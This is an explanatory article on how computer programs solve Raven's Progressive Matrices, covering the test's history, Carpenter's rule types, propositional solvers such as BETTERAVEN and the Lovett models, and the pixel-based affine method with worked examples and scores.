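# How computers solve Raven's Progressive Matrices: object-free methods and rule-learning models

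## Raven's matrices and the ways a machine can read them

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a family of non-verbal intelligence tests. Most problems show a matrix, which is a grid of geometric figures called panels, with the bottom right panel missing. The test-taker chooses the missing panel from six or eight candidates below the grid. The problems need no reading and very little schooling, and people's scores on them correlate strongly with scores on other reasoning tests, so psychologists have long used them as a quick measure of general intelligence.

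Researchers have written programs for such puzzles since the 1960s. Many start from a propositional description of each panel, which is a list of symbols such as "large black triangle, left of circle". A smaller group works on the pixels of a scanned page without first finding separate shapes in a panel. These are called object-free solvers, though the label is open to dispute because it depends on what counts as detecting an object. They include the affine method, which rotates, flips and overlays whole panels; the fractal method, which rebuilds one panel from blocks of another; and the Structural Affinity method, which infers the rule that generated a row. Neural networks and general-purpose AI models have since taken on the same puzzles. How much we can learn about abstract reasoning from a solver's score depends heavily on what the programmer supplied beforehand.

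### The test and its versions

John C. Raven developed the first version of the test in Britain in the 1930s, while working with the geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose on the causes of intellectual disability. In *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Yang and Kunda (2023) trace the format to the practical needs of that study. Raven had to test parents and children of all ages in homes, schools and workplaces. The standard test batteries took hours, some people could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions.

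The theory behind the test came from the psychologist Charles Spearman, with whom Raven had studied. Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general factor, *g*. Within *g* he distinguished eductive ability, making sense of confusing material and drawing out the relations in it, from reproductive ability, recalling what one has learned. Raven designed the matrices to measure eductive ability and a separate vocabulary scale to measure reproductive ability. The matrices correlated so well with other tests that psychologists came to regard them as one of the best single measures of *g*, as Kunda, McGreggor and Goel (2013) note in *A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices*. That correlation holds across people, but a program written only for matrices has no other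 test scores for its result to correlate with.

Four versions of the printed test matter for the machine solvers:

| Version | First published | Problems | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SPM) | 1938 | 60, in Sets A to E | The general population |
| Coloured (CPM) | 1947 | 36, in Sets A, Ab and B | Young children, elderly people, people with brain injuries |
| Advanced (APM) | 1947 | 48, in Sets I (12) and II (36) | Adults of higher ability |
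| Standard Plus (SPM Plus) | 1998 | 60, in Sets A to E | The general population, with harder problems in Sets C to E |

The CPM consists of Sets A and B from the SPM, with a set of intermediate difficulty, Ab, between them. The APM began as a 1943 draft for the British War Office, which wanted a test to separate strong candidates for officer training. Its Set II originally had 48 problems, of which 12 were removed in 1962. The SPM Plus was introduced because test scores had risen steadily over the decades, leaving too many people near the top of the SPM.

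Each set of the SPM has twelve problems, and the difficulty rises within a set and from one set to the next. Sets A and B have 2×2 matrices with six candidate answers, and Sets C, D and E have 3×3 matrices with eight. The exceptions are the first problems of Set A, which show one continuous pattern with a piece cut out. Kunda and colleagues treated these as 2×2 matrices too, giving their solver three matrix images and six candidate images for every problem in Sets A and B. Later problems involve number, logical combination, and shapes that change places from row to row, and the hardest combine several such patterns.

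Blind guessing on the SPM scores 8.5 out of 60 on average, with 4 points from the 24 problems that have six candidates and 4.5 from the 36 that have eight. Guessing scores an average of 2 out of 12 in Sets A and B and 1.5 out of 12 in each of the others, so a solver that gets one or two problems right in Set D is performing at about chance level. On the CPM, guessing averages 6 out of 36, but a machine can beat that without having learned anything. In *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test*, Hua and Kunda (2019) found that a neural network with random, untrained weights averaged about 8 over many runs. They attribute the difference to the network's structure, which picks up some regularities in pictures before any training.

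The way examiners give the test also matters for machines. On the practice problems, the examiner tells the test-taker which candidate is correct but never explains why. Yang and Kunda regard this as essential because the test measures the ability to work out what kind of pattern to look for. A programmer who writes a list of possible patterns into a solver has already done some of that work. Yang and Kunda call it "a big misuse" to treat the test as plain problem-solving and then make large claims about an AI system's abilities.

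Almost none of the example problems in this literature come from the test itself. Someone who has seen the real problems can memorise the answers or get coaching on them, which would spoil the test for schools, employers and clinics. The same worry led the publisher to issue parallel forms of the SPM and CPM in 1998. Researchers therefore draw imitations that follow the same rules with different figures. One exception is Macmillan's *Sample item from Raven's Progressive Matrices test*, a textbook figure that shows an item from the parallel form with permission from the copyright holder, Pearson. Because the real problems are kept secret, a reader without the booklet cannot check why a program failed on a particular one.

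### Carpenter's five rules

The standard account of what the patterns are comes from the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, examined the APM and found that five types of rule cover almost all of it. They also built a program around these rules, but the rules have had a longer life than the program, and the big computer-generated collections of matrices draw on them too. Reading along a row, they are:

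- **Constant in a row.** A feature stays the same along the row and changes from row to row. The lines are vertical throughout the first row, horizontal throughout the second and oblique throughout the third.
- **Quantitative pairwise progression.** A quantity rises or falls by a step from each panel to the next. The row shows one black square, then two, then three.
- **Figure addition or subtraction.** The third panel is the first two combined, or the first with the second taken away. A vertical line and a horizontal line make a cross.
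- **Distribution of three values.** Three variants of a feature each appear once in every row, in varying order. One row has a diamond, a triangle and a square; the next has a triangle, a square and a diamond.
- **Distribution of two values.** A figure appears in two panels of the row and is absent from the third. A dot is in the first and third panels but not in the second.

The categories overlap. An arrow that points to twelve o'clock, then four, then eight could show a distribution of three values or a steady rotation by 120 degrees. Distribution of two values can also be read as a kind of addition in which anything present in both of the first two panels cancels out. Yang and Kunda note that, in logical terms, ordinary figure addition is OR and this cancelling version is XOR, "one or the other but not both". Two of the 34 problems that Carpenter and colleagues analysed fitted none of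 the five types.

When a problem combines several rules, a solver that knows the rules must still decide which parts of the panels go together. Carpenter and colleagues call this correspondence finding. For example, if one panel has a shaded square and the next has a shaded triangle and an unshaded square, the first square might correspond to the unshaded square or to the shaded triangle. In their first experiment, the number of rules in a problem, leaving out constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in college students' error rates between problems.

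### The bar example

An invented puzzle, the bar example, shows figure addition at a scale small enough to work through by hand. Every panel is a square of 3×3 pixels. The first row of the matrix, A to C, is complete, and the last row has G and H and then the gap. The middle row plays no part. With # for a black pixel and a dot for a white one, the two rows are:

```
A      B      C
.#.    ...    .#.
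.#.    .##    .##
.#.    ...    .#.

G      H      ?
#..    ##.
#..    ...
#..    ...
```

There are four candidates:

```
1      2      3      4
##.    #..    .#.    .#.
#..    #..    #..    .##
#..    #..    #..    .#.
```

The table lists the black pixels as (row, column), counting from the top left corner.

| Panel | Black pixels | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) | |
| B | (2,2), (2,3) | |
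| C | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) | A and B combined |
| G | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | |
| H | (1,1), (1,2) | |
| Candidate 1 | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (3,1) | G and H combined |
| Candidate 2 | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | G repeated |
| Candidate 3 | (1,2), (2,1), (3,1) | Pixels in exactly one of G and H |
| Candidate 4 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) | C repeated |

Candidate 1 is correct. Candidate 3 would be correct if the rule were the kind of addition in which overlapping black pixels cancel, but the complete row rules that out because pixel (2,2) is black in A, B and C. A solver that took the row to be roughly constant might choose candidate 2, since A and C differ by only one pixel. Candidate 4 copies a panel already in the matrix, which is a common type of wrong answer in such puzzles.

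Solvers compare only rows, not columns, and they compare panels as they are, without shifting one across the other. Both restrictions reduce the amount of arithmetic.

### Pictures or descriptions

People see A and G as the same vertical bar in two places. A propositional description preserves this similarity, since only one item changes between "vertical bar, middle column" for A and "vertical bar, left column" for G. Comparing the pixels without shifting either image loses the similarity, because A and G have no black pixels in common.

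In 1974 the psychologist Earl Hunt described two solving procedures that differ in this respect. As Kunda and colleagues describe them, Hunt's "Analytic" procedure turns each panel into a list of features, then applies operations such as constancy, addition and subtraction to the features along a row or column to build a partial description of the answer. If exactly one candidate fits the description, it stops; otherwise it refines the description or tries another. The "Gestalt" procedure, named after the psychology of perceiving wholes, keeps the panels as pictures. It tries visual operations, such as continuing lines across the gap or laying one panel over another, until the result matches a candidate. Hunt implemented neither procedure.

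*Addressing the Raven's Progressive Matrices Test of "General" Intelligence* (Kunda, McGreggor and Goel, 2009) starts from the possibility that the two could give the same answers on part of the test. The size of that part is unsettled. Hunt thought that perceptual methods such as line continuation would work on only the first several problems of the APM's Set I. Carpenter and colleagues agreed, holding that the rest of Set I and most of Set II required analysis. Object-free solvers test that judgement with a wider range of pixel operations than Hunt had in mind.

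People seem to use both approaches. In a 1995 experiment that Kunda and colleagues cite, DeShon, Chan and Weissbein had participants describe their reasoning aloud while they took the APM. As predicted, participants did worse on the problems that people would normally solve visually. Kunda and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust think-aloud studies, because talking may push people towards verbal methods. The first experiment of Carpenter and colleagues was such a study, but they had also tested 19 students in silence, whose errors fell on much the same problems (a correlation of 0.93). So talking probably did not change which problems were hard, though it could still have changed how the students solved them.

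### Two routes to an answer

Solvers also differ in when they use the candidates. A predict-then-match solver builds the missing panel, then chooses the candidate most like it. In the bar example, it would find that C is A and B combined, combine G and H in the same way, and look for the result among the four candidates. A try-each-candidate solver places each candidate in the gap and keeps the one that fits best. In the bar example, that is the candidate whose relation to G and H is most like C's relation to A and B. Hua and Kunda call the two strategies constructive matching and response elimination, terms they take from a 1984 study of how people solve geometric analogies.

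Predict-then-match is harder, because the solver has to produce a picture or description of something it has never received. But researchers can inspect the prediction, so they can tell when the solver chose the right candidate only because a wrong prediction happened to be closest to it. Trying each candidate requires only a way of ranking completed rows, but the ranking may depend on some peculiarity of the candidates themselves, such as one of them resembling all the others.

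### Measuring similarity

Either way, the solver needs a number for how alike two things are. The object-free methods mostly borrow one from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated objects as collections of features and similarity as a matter of matching them. In his ratio formula, the similarity of X and Y is

S(X, Y) = f(X ∩ Y) / [ f(X ∩ Y) + α·f(X − Y) + β·f(Y − X) ]

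Here X ∩ Y stands for the features that X and Y share, X − Y for those only X has, and Y − X for those only Y has. The function f measures the size of a set of features, usually by counting them, and the weights α and β set how much the unshared features on each side count against the match. With both weights at 1, the denominator becomes the number of features found in either object:

J(X, Y) = f(X ∩ Y) / f(X ∪ Y)

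This is the Jaccard similarity. It equals 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they share nothing.

With black pixels as the features, A and C in the bar example share three of the four pixels found in either, so their similarity is 0.75. If the weight α stayed at 1 but β dropped to 0, the extra pixel in C would not count and the similarity would rise to 1. Compared with the correct answer, candidates 2 and 3 each score 0.75 and candidate 4 scores 1/7, or about 0.14.

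Scanned pages contain greys as well as black and white. On a scale where white is 0 and black is 1, the shared part of two pixels is the smaller of their values and the combined part is the larger, and the solver sums each over the whole panel. (The 2013 paper by Kunda and colleagues uses this scale but pairs intersection with the maximum and union with the minimum, apparently by mistake.) Because the measure treats each pixel as an independent feature, two copies of a thin line one pixel apart score 0, as A and G do. A solver that relies on Jaccard similarity therefore usually has to search for the best alignment first.

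## Solvers given shapes and rules in advance

A solver that starts from propositional descriptions does not need to align pixels, but someone has to produce the descriptions. For the best-known solvers of this kind, people produced them partly or entirely by hand and also programmed in the kinds of pattern to look for.

### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

Carpenter and colleagues built two programs for the APM. FAIRAVEN was meant to perform like an average college student and BETTERAVEN like the best ones. Both are production systems, collections of if-then rules called productions. A working memory holds the description of the puzzle, the current goals and any partial results. When the "if" part of a production matches something in working memory, the program carries out the "then" part, which usually adds something for other productions to act on. The productions deal with relations among the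 parts of a puzzle. *Fractals and Ravens* (McGreggor, Kunda and Goel, 2014) gives the example of a dark region that fills the top half of the figure in one row and the bottom half in another.

The researchers wrote a symbolic description of every panel, based on how participants had described the figures, so neither program received a picture. They also wrote the rules. Kunda and colleagues point out that the researchers did this by inspecting the test beforehand, then checked the rules against what participants said while solving it.

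FAIRAVEN matches shapes across the panels of a row, first those of the same kind and then whatever is left over. It looks for a rule that fits each set of matched shapes. After doing this for the first two rows, it keeps what their rules have in common and applies the result to the last row to build the missing panel. It has all of Carpenter's five rules except distribution of two values.

BETTERAVEN also has the distribution-of-two-values rule. It can leave a shape unmatched, which the rule requires because the figure is absent from one panel. It also adds a goal monitor, which makes the program backtrack and look for alternatives if the rules found in the first two rows disagree. According to Ragni and Neubert's *Solving Raven's IQ-tests*, BETTERAVEN tests for a constant first, then for pairwise progression, distribution of three values, figure addition or subtraction, and finally distribution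 of two values.

The researchers ran the programs on 34 of the 48 APM problems. FAIRAVEN solved 23 and BETTERAVEN solved 32. BETTERAVEN missed only the two problems that fit none of the five rules, so its score mostly measures how well those rules cover the 34 problems, given a suitable description of each.

Carpenter and colleagues attributed the nine-problem gap between the programs mainly to goal management, and argued that good test-takers have the working memory to keep track of more goals at once. Later studies found that problems with more rules or more complex rules are harder, which fits this account. However, the two totals alone cannot show that goal management explains most of the gap, because BETTERAVEN also has an extra rule and a better way of matching shapes.

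### A two-rule puzzle

An invented puzzle shows what the matching involves. Every panel has an outline, and some also have a dot.

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, dot | square, dot | triangle |
| Row 2 | square | triangle, dot | circle, dot |
| Row 3 | triangle, dot | circle | ? |

In row 1, BETTERAVEN matches the two dots because they are the same shape. It then matches the circle with the square because they are left over. The triangle resembles nothing else in the row, so it joins the circle and square. BETTERAVEN must now find rules for two sets, one with the circle, square and triangle, and the other with the two dots and nothing in the third panel.

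The outlines fit the distribution-of-three-values rule, but not the constant or progression rules. For the dots, the solver tries figure subtraction before distribution of two values, and subtraction fits because a dot minus a dot leaves nothing.

Row 2 has the same three outlines in a different order. Its first panel has no dot, and the other two have one each. Subtraction fails because taking a dot from a panel without one cannot leave a dot, but addition works. The dots in the two rows now follow different rules, and FAIRAVEN has no other rule to apply. BETTERAVEN backtracks and finds that distribution of two values fits both rows. Row 3 already has a triangle and a circle, so the missing outline is a square. The rule puts dots in two panels of each row, and row 3 has only one so far, so the missing panel must have a dot. The program predicts a square with a dot and looks for the closest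 candidate.

The matching was easy because the dots gave the program a starting point. If it had matched the triangle with the dots instead, the remaining sequence would have been circle, square, nothing. That fits none of the five rules, so the program would have had to match the row again. With two unlike shapes in every panel, there are two ways to pair each panel with the next, so there are four ways to match the row. With three shapes there are 36, and with four there are 576. The program has to test the rules separately for each way of matching the row, and allowing shapes to go unmatched adds many more ways.

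Matching by name avoids most of this search, but whoever writes the description chooses the names. If that person calls two slightly different figures "triangle", they have already made the match. Ragni and Neubert's solver also matches by name, and it receives the groupings along with the puzzle. They report that this made some problems easier for the program than for people, whose main difficulty was deciding which of several similar shapes belong together.

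### Structure mapping

Lovett, Forbus and Usher (2010), in *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, left more of the description to the program. They redrew each SPM problem in PowerPoint as vector graphics, which store shapes as outlines rather than pixels. They decided by eye where one shape ended and the next began, following Gestalt grouping principles, and marked which shapes belonged to which panel. In one problem they replaced a dotted line with a grey one.

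A program called CogSketch then wrote the descriptions. It works out which shapes are left of, inside or overlapping others, and records features such as relative size and symmetry. The descriptions are qualitative, so they record that a circle is left of a square but not by how much. CogSketch can describe a panel as groups of similar shapes, as single shapes or as the edges within a shape, and the solver starts with groups, the coarsest level.

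To compare two descriptions, the solver uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on Dedre Gentner's theory of how people draw analogies. The idea is to match things by the role they play. Suppose one panel has a black circle inside a square and the next has a white star inside a hexagon. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Each panel becomes a list of statements, such as *inside(circle, square)* and *inside(star, hexagon)*, along with attributes such as *black(circle)*.
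2. The engine lines up statements that use the same relation. This pairs the circle with the star and the square with the hexagon, and nothing may have more than one partner.
3. It calculates a similarity score from how much of the structure lines up and how deeply the matching statements are nested.
4. Statements with no counterpart, such as the circle being black, become the differences between the panels.

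No two shapes here have the same name, so BETTERAVEN's first way of matching would not pair any of them. The shared relation determines which shapes match.

The solver collects the differences along each row into what Lovett and colleagues call a pattern of variance, then uses the engine again to compare the patterns of the first two rows. If the patterns are similar enough, it keeps what they share. If not, it describes the rows in another way and compares them again.

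The solver can describe a row in four ways. It first records what changes from panel to panel, such as a shape shrinking. If that fails, it records what each panel contains, which suits rows that all have a square, a circle and a diamond. It can then ignore which shapes appear together in a panel. Finally, it returns to recording changes but allows only identical shapes to match, which suits figures that appear in two panels out of three. Once it has a description that works, it places each candidate in the gap and picks the one that makes the last row most like the other two, counting a tie as no answer.

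The solver can also revise how it divides a figure into shapes. Panel C of the bar example is a vertical bar with a short arm, and someone redrawing it might well enter it as one shape, which would match neither A nor B. The solver can break the shapes into edges, find which edges correspond across the panels and regroup them accordingly. C then becomes two shapes, one from A and one from B, and the solver can detect the addition.

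Lovett and colleagues tested the solver on the 48 problems in Sets B to E of the SPM, and it solved 44. They converted this to 56 out of 60 by assuming full marks on Set A, since people who do that well on the later sets usually get all of Set A right.

### What makes a problem hard for people

In *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, Lovett and Forbus (2017) ran their new model on Set A instead of relying on that assumption. The model again scored 56 out of 60, with full marks on Sets A to C and ten each on D and E. This score is at the 75th percentile for American adults by 1993 norms. One of the four misses was the last problem in Set E, which the researchers counted as wrong without running the model on it because they had trouble redrawing it.

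The 2017 model first tries to predict the missing panel without using the candidates. If that fails, it tests each candidate in turn. It solved 43 problems by prediction and nine by testing candidates. The other four were in Set A, and it solved them by scanning the picture for a repeating texture and choosing the candidate that continued it. Although the model is built around shapes and relations, it uses this pixel method for problems where the candidates are pieces cut out of a pattern.

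The four problems the model missed were among the six hardest for people, according to the 1993 norms. Two of them depend on details that the model's descriptions leave out, such as the number of edges in a shape or whether its sides are curved. The last problem in Set E requires counting the loops on the outside of a figure and subtracting the loops on the inside.

Lovett and Forbus also asked which of the problems the model solved would be hard for people. They switched off one operation at a time, a procedure called ablation, and noted which problems the model then failed. If people found those problems difficult, the operation was probably hard for them. The analysis covered 31 of the 3×3 problems and used the 1993 norms for human difficulty.

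In the first version, five operations together accounted for 48% of the variation in difficulty. The two that stood out were comparing the first and last panels of a row, skipping the one between, and breaking shapes into edges and regrouping them in a complicated way. Both made problems harder. Adding a count of how many things change along the row raised the figure to 63%. The final version accounted for 67%, and in it problems were also harder when the solver had to treat shapes separately from the panels they appear in.

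I would be inclined to read 67% as an upper limit.

Lovett and Forbus revised their list of factors while fitting it to the same 31 problems, and only two of those problems needed the complicated regrouping. For future work, they suggest using new problems designed to require particular operations, which would be a fairer test.

They left out one problem that the model solved, the last in Set C, because people find it far harder than the model's steps would suggest. A shape grows longer in each row, but it becomes long enough to overlap another shape only in the missing panel. The model's prediction lacked this overlap but was still close enough to the correct answer for the model to choose it. People may reject that answer because it looks out of place.

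### Cirillo and Ström's solver

The program in Cirillo and Ström's master's thesis, *An Anthropomorphic Solver for Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2010), had the harder task of drawing the missing panel without using the candidate answers. They prepared a vector graphics file for each of the 36 problems in Sets C to E, and wrote into the program seven patterns that they had found by examining how they solved the problems themselves.

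The program turns each file into a description with four layers, from bottom to top: attributes such as height and colour, single elements, groups of elements, and whole panels. It groups elements that always appear together in a panel, so the two strokes of an X become one figure.

It then looks for a pattern at the coarsest level that works, starting with whole panels, then the number of objects in each, and then the objects themselves. At each level it tries the patterns that apply there in a fixed order: identity, distribution of three, numeric progression, movement across the panel, and the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. A pattern has to hold in the first two rows or columns before the program uses it to fill in part of the last. The program stops when the panel is complete or there is nothing left to try.

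The program solved 28 of the 36 problems, eight in Set C and ten each in Sets D and E. Cirillo and Ström argue that three of the eight failures were unavoidable, because the matrix does not determine the exact size or position of the missing figures, and a solver can find these only by looking at the answer choices. Most of the other five involved shapes that stretch or change form, which none of the seven patterns covers.

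Two patterns, distribution of three and XOR, were enough to solve 21 problems. Cirillo and Ström conclude that a person who knew only a few patterns could do very well on the test. That may be true, but they chose the patterns while looking at the problems. The patterns may carry over only partly to the APM. Cirillo and Ström expected the unchanged program to solve seven of the 12 problems in Set I and about 15 of the 36 in Set II, though they did not run it on them.

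The thesis did not convert the score into an IQ. A later article on the same solver, *An Anthropomorphic Method for Progressive Matrix Problems* by Strannegård, Cirillo and Ström, estimated the IQ at roughly 100.

### How much of the work was done by hand

The main criticism of these solvers is that people did the hard part by supplying the shapes and rules. Cirillo and Ström, citing earlier critics, say that, strictly speaking, FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN solved only much simplified versions of Raven's problems, without pictures. In defence, Carpenter and colleagues argued that seeing the figures correctly cannot be what makes the matrices a good test, because the matrices also predict scores on non-visual tests.

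Lovett and colleagues answer that finding the right description may itself draw on a general ability to abstract, which people also use outside vision. The four problems their own solver missed give this some support. In two of them, its descriptions lacked the necessary features, and people also find those two hard. Lovett and colleagues estimate that BETTERAVEN's principles would score 59 out of 60 on the SPM with perfect descriptions. A solver given the features in advance scores higher, but it doesn't help explain why people struggle.

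The best argument for the Lovett models is that their mistakes identify many of the problems people get wrong and provide a possible reason for each. The mistakes do not predict which wrong answer people will choose.

The same criticism applies to them less strongly, since the experimenters still decided where each shape began and ended. The solver can revise those decisions by regrouping, but it starts from a division into shapes that a person thought sensible. The ways of describing a row were also built in, whereas people may learn them during the test, as Lovett and Forbus acknowledge.

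Cirillo and Ström defend starting from vector graphics by arguing that people are aware of the objects on a page, not a grid of dots, and reason about those objects. This is a reasonable account of conscious problem-solving, but it does not explain how a person or program identifies objects from the printed page, or whether a solver needs to identify them at all.

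## The affine method: rotating, flipping and overlaying pictures

The affine method searches for an operation on whole pictures, such as a quarter turn or an overlay, that produces one panel of a row from the others. It then applies the same operation to the row with the gap, without identifying any objects. Kunda, McGreggor and Goel described an early version in *Taking a Look (Literally!) at the Raven's Intelligence Test* (2010) and a fuller one in a 2013 paper. Kunda's doctoral dissertation, *Visual Problem Solving in Autism, Psychometrics, and AI* (2013), named the method Affine and Set Transformation Induction (ASTI).

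Affine transformations keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. They include stretching and slanting, but ASTI uses only rotations, reflections and shifts. The "set" in the name refers to overlays, which treat a picture as a set of black pixels.

ASTI is a predict-then-match solver based on the assumptions that a single picture operation relates the panels in a row or column and that parallel rows or columns share that operation.

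For the 2013 tests, Kunda and colleagues scanned the SPM booklet, straightened each page by hand and cut it into panels and candidates, without redrawing any figures. Panels measured roughly 135 by 90 pixels in the 2×2 problems and 80 by 60 in the 3×3 problems. To remove specks and smudges, the program set every pixel value below 0.5 to 0 (white).

### Turning one panel into another

Given two panels, A and B, ASTI works out how to get from A to B as follows:

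1. It applies a base transformation to A. There are eight of these: rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with or without a flip.
2. It slides the result across B, tries every possible shift and keeps the one with the highest Jaccard similarity. This similarity is the fit of the transformation.
3. It looks at the pixels that still differ. If B has more extra black than the transformed A, ASTI stores B's extra pixels as a picture, X, to add. If the transformed A has more, ASTI stores A's extra pixels as X, to subtract.
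4. It repeats this for the other base transformations and keeps the one with the best fit.

The result is a composite transformation:

T(A) = shift(t(A), x, y) ⊕ X ≈ B

Here t is the base transformation, (x, y) is the shift, and ⊕ is pixel-by-pixel addition or subtraction. To apply the transformation to another panel, Z, ASTI uses the same t, shift and X:

T(Z) = shift(t(Z), x, y) ⊕ X

The 2013 paper has an equals sign before B, but with ordinary black and white pixels, the two sides are exactly equal only if all the extra pixels are in one picture. Otherwise, adding or subtracting X leaves some differences.

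The fit doesn't take X into account. If it did, every transformation could fit almost perfectly, because adding or removing enough pixels will turn any picture into any other. The 2010 version was less strict. It scored each match three ways, two of which ignored the extra pixels on one side, and kept the highest score. In Kunda and colleagues' 2010 example, one pair of panels had a similarity of 0.335 but scored 0.951 when the solver ignored the extra pixels on one side.

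ASTI repeats the search for different pairs of panels, chooses the pair with the best fit, and applies that pair's transformation to the parallel row or column with the missing panel. In a 2×2 matrix with A and B on top and C below, it can find the transformation from A to B and apply it to C, or find the one from A to C and apply it to B.

Kunda and colleagues worked through a 2×2 puzzle that they had drawn with rulers and stencils to copy the slight imprecision of the printed test. Kunda's dissertation lists its scores. The best fit along the top row is a left-to-right reflection, at 0.697, and the best fit down the first column is a top-to-bottom reflection, at 0.608. ASTI uses the row because its score is higher. It reflects the bottom left panel and subtracts the few extra pixels. The result has a similarity of 0.503 to one candidate answer and at most 0.277 to the others.

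Two pictures that look alike can score only 0.503 because small errors in drawing and scanning put many line pixels slightly out of place. Over the 35 SPM problems that the standard version solved, the similarity between the prediction and the chosen candidate averaged 0.599. ASTI solves a problem when the right candidate scores higher than the others, even if its score is well below 1.

### Overlaying two panels

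In a 3×3 matrix, the third panel of a row may be a combination of the first two. ASTI therefore has five operations that take two panels, A and B, and produce a third:

| Operation | Which pixels are black in the result |
|---|---|
| Union | Those black in A, B or both |
| Intersection | Those black in both |
| A minus B | Those black only in A |
| B minus A | Those black only in B |
| XOR | Those black in exactly one of the two |

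Kunda arrived at these five operations by elimination. Two black-or-white pixels have four possible combinations, and an operation gives black or white for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible operations. Kunda ruled out the eight that turn two white pixels black, because they would fill in the blank paper. Of the rest, one makes everything white and two copy one panel and ignore the other, which leaves the five in the table. Union and intersection treat grey pixels as the Jaccard measure does, and the other three use differences.

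Together with the base transformations, these operations cover much of Carpenter's list. Leaving a panel unchanged handles a constant in a row. Union and subtraction handle figure addition or subtraction, and XOR handles distribution of two values. ASTI can handle a progression if every row adds the same pixels in the same place, because it can reuse X. It has no equivalent for distribution of three values.

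In the bar example, the operations fit the complete row as follows, with no shifting:

| Operation | Fit with C |
|---|---|
| Union of A and B | 1.0 |
| XOR of A and B | 0.75 |
| A unchanged | 0.75 |
| A minus B | 0.5 |
| Intersection of A and B | 0.25 |
| B minus A | 0.25 |

ASTI chooses union and overlays G and H. The prediction is identical to candidate 1, the correct answer, so it scores 1.0 against it. It scores 0.75, 0.75 and 0.14 against the other three candidates.

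Without union, ASTI would have got the puzzle wrong. XOR would have produced candidate 3 exactly. If ASTI had left A unchanged, X would have been the pixel at (2,3), which is in C but not in A. Adding that pixel to G gives an image with a similarity of 0.75 to candidate 2 and only 0.6 to the correct answer. When ASTI lacks the right operation, it still gives an answer, and that answer can score highly.

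### Three versions and their scores

Kunda and colleagues tested the standard method described above and two variants on all 60 SPM problems. One variant replaces Jaccard similarity with a measure based on squared differences, and the other averages the fit over several rows or columns.

| Version | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D | Set E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 35 |
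| Squared differences | 11 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 33 |
| Averaging | 12 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 38 |

All three did very well on Sets A and B. Kunda and colleagues point out that a propositional description of one of Set A's continuous patterns could need dozens or even hundreds of elements. ASTI can represent these patterns as easily as any other picture, and it solves them with the same search it uses elsewhere.

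The squared-differences version scores two pictures by

s(A, B) = 1 / (1 + Σ(A − B)²)

where the sum runs over all the pixels. Only pixels that differ affect the score. Two pictures that share four black pixels and differ in two score 1/3, and so do two that share only two and differ in two. Their Jaccard similarities are 0.67 and 0.5.

This version failed on four of the eight Set C problems that the standard version solved. Most of the shapes in Set C have solid or textured fills, and the squared-differences score doesn't count the area that two shapes share. For example, two black squares of 10×10 pixels that are out of line by one pixel share 90 pixels and differ in 20, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 but a squared-differences score of 0.05. Two 10-pixel lines that don't overlap also differ in 20 pixels and get the same 0.05.

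In Set E, where most figures consist of thin lines, the squared-differences version solved four problems that the standard version missed and missed one that the standard version solved. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the right operation produces a figure of six pixels, and four of them overlap the six in the real panel. The Jaccard similarity is 0.5, and four pixels differ. A wrong operation on two busier panels might match 24 pixels and differ in six, for a similarity of 0.8. The wrong operation scores higher on Jaccard similarity, but the right one scores higher on squared differences, by 0.20 to 0.14.

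Kunda and colleagues suggest that the two measures differ in how well they line up filled shapes and thin lines, but that can't be the whole explanation. In pure black and white, both measures give the same best shift for any two pictures, as long as no pixels slide off the edge, because both scores rise as the overlap grows. Their results differ when ASTI compares matches with different amounts of black, such as when choosing between rows, operations or candidates. The scans contained some greys, so alignment may have played a small part.

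The two versions solved 29 of the same problems, and Kunda and colleagues concluded that the choice of measure had little effect on the method's overall ability. The choice mattered more in the later version in Kunda's dissertation, which solved 50 problems with Jaccard similarity but only 32 with squared differences.

For 3×3 matrices, the averaging version of ASTI averages each operation's fit over all the complete rows or columns and chooses the operation with the highest average. It then makes its prediction from the single row or column that fits best. Averaging helps because a 3×3 matrix usually repeats its rule, and one row may not be enough to identify it. For example, if the first two panels of a row don't overlap, union and XOR give the same picture, and both can have a fit of 1.0. A second row in which the panels do overlap shows which is right, but the standard version considers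 only one row at a time. Averaging solved five problems that the standard version missed, two in Set C and three in Set E, but missed one in each set that the standard version solved.

### Why Set D went wrong

Each version solved only one of the twelve problems in Set D, which is no better than guessing. People with total scores in the mid-30s usually solve six or seven of them. People also find Set E harder than Set D, but all three versions did better on Set E.

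The 2010 version had the same weakness. It also solved 35 problems, about the median for ten-year-olds in the United States, but it scored higher on Set B and lower on Set D than expected for that total. According to the test's scoring instructions, a total may not reflect general ability if any set is more than two points away from its expected score. ASTI's score is therefore not equivalent to a child's score of 35, even by the test's own rules.

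Kunda and colleagues found that nearly all the Set D problems involve figures that change places from row to row, panels whose parts follow different rules, or both. A simple invented matrix shows the difficulty with figures that change places:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| circle | square | triangle |
| triangle | circle | square |
| square | triangle | ? |

The missing panel is a circle. From the first panel to the second, a circle becomes a square in the top row, but a triangle becomes a circle in the middle row. The rows don't share a picture operation, so the problem breaks one of ASTI's basic assumptions. If ASTI learns the change from circle to square and applies it to the triangle in the last row, it gets a triangle with some pixels added or removed. The closest candidate is then likely to be another triangle. ASTI could still get the answer right if it happened to choose a pair with the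 right figures.

Panels with several parts cause a different problem. Suppose each panel has a small shape inside a frame, and the frame stays the same along a row while the inner shapes change places. ASTI applies one operation to every pixel in the panel, so it cannot keep the frame and replace the shape inside it.

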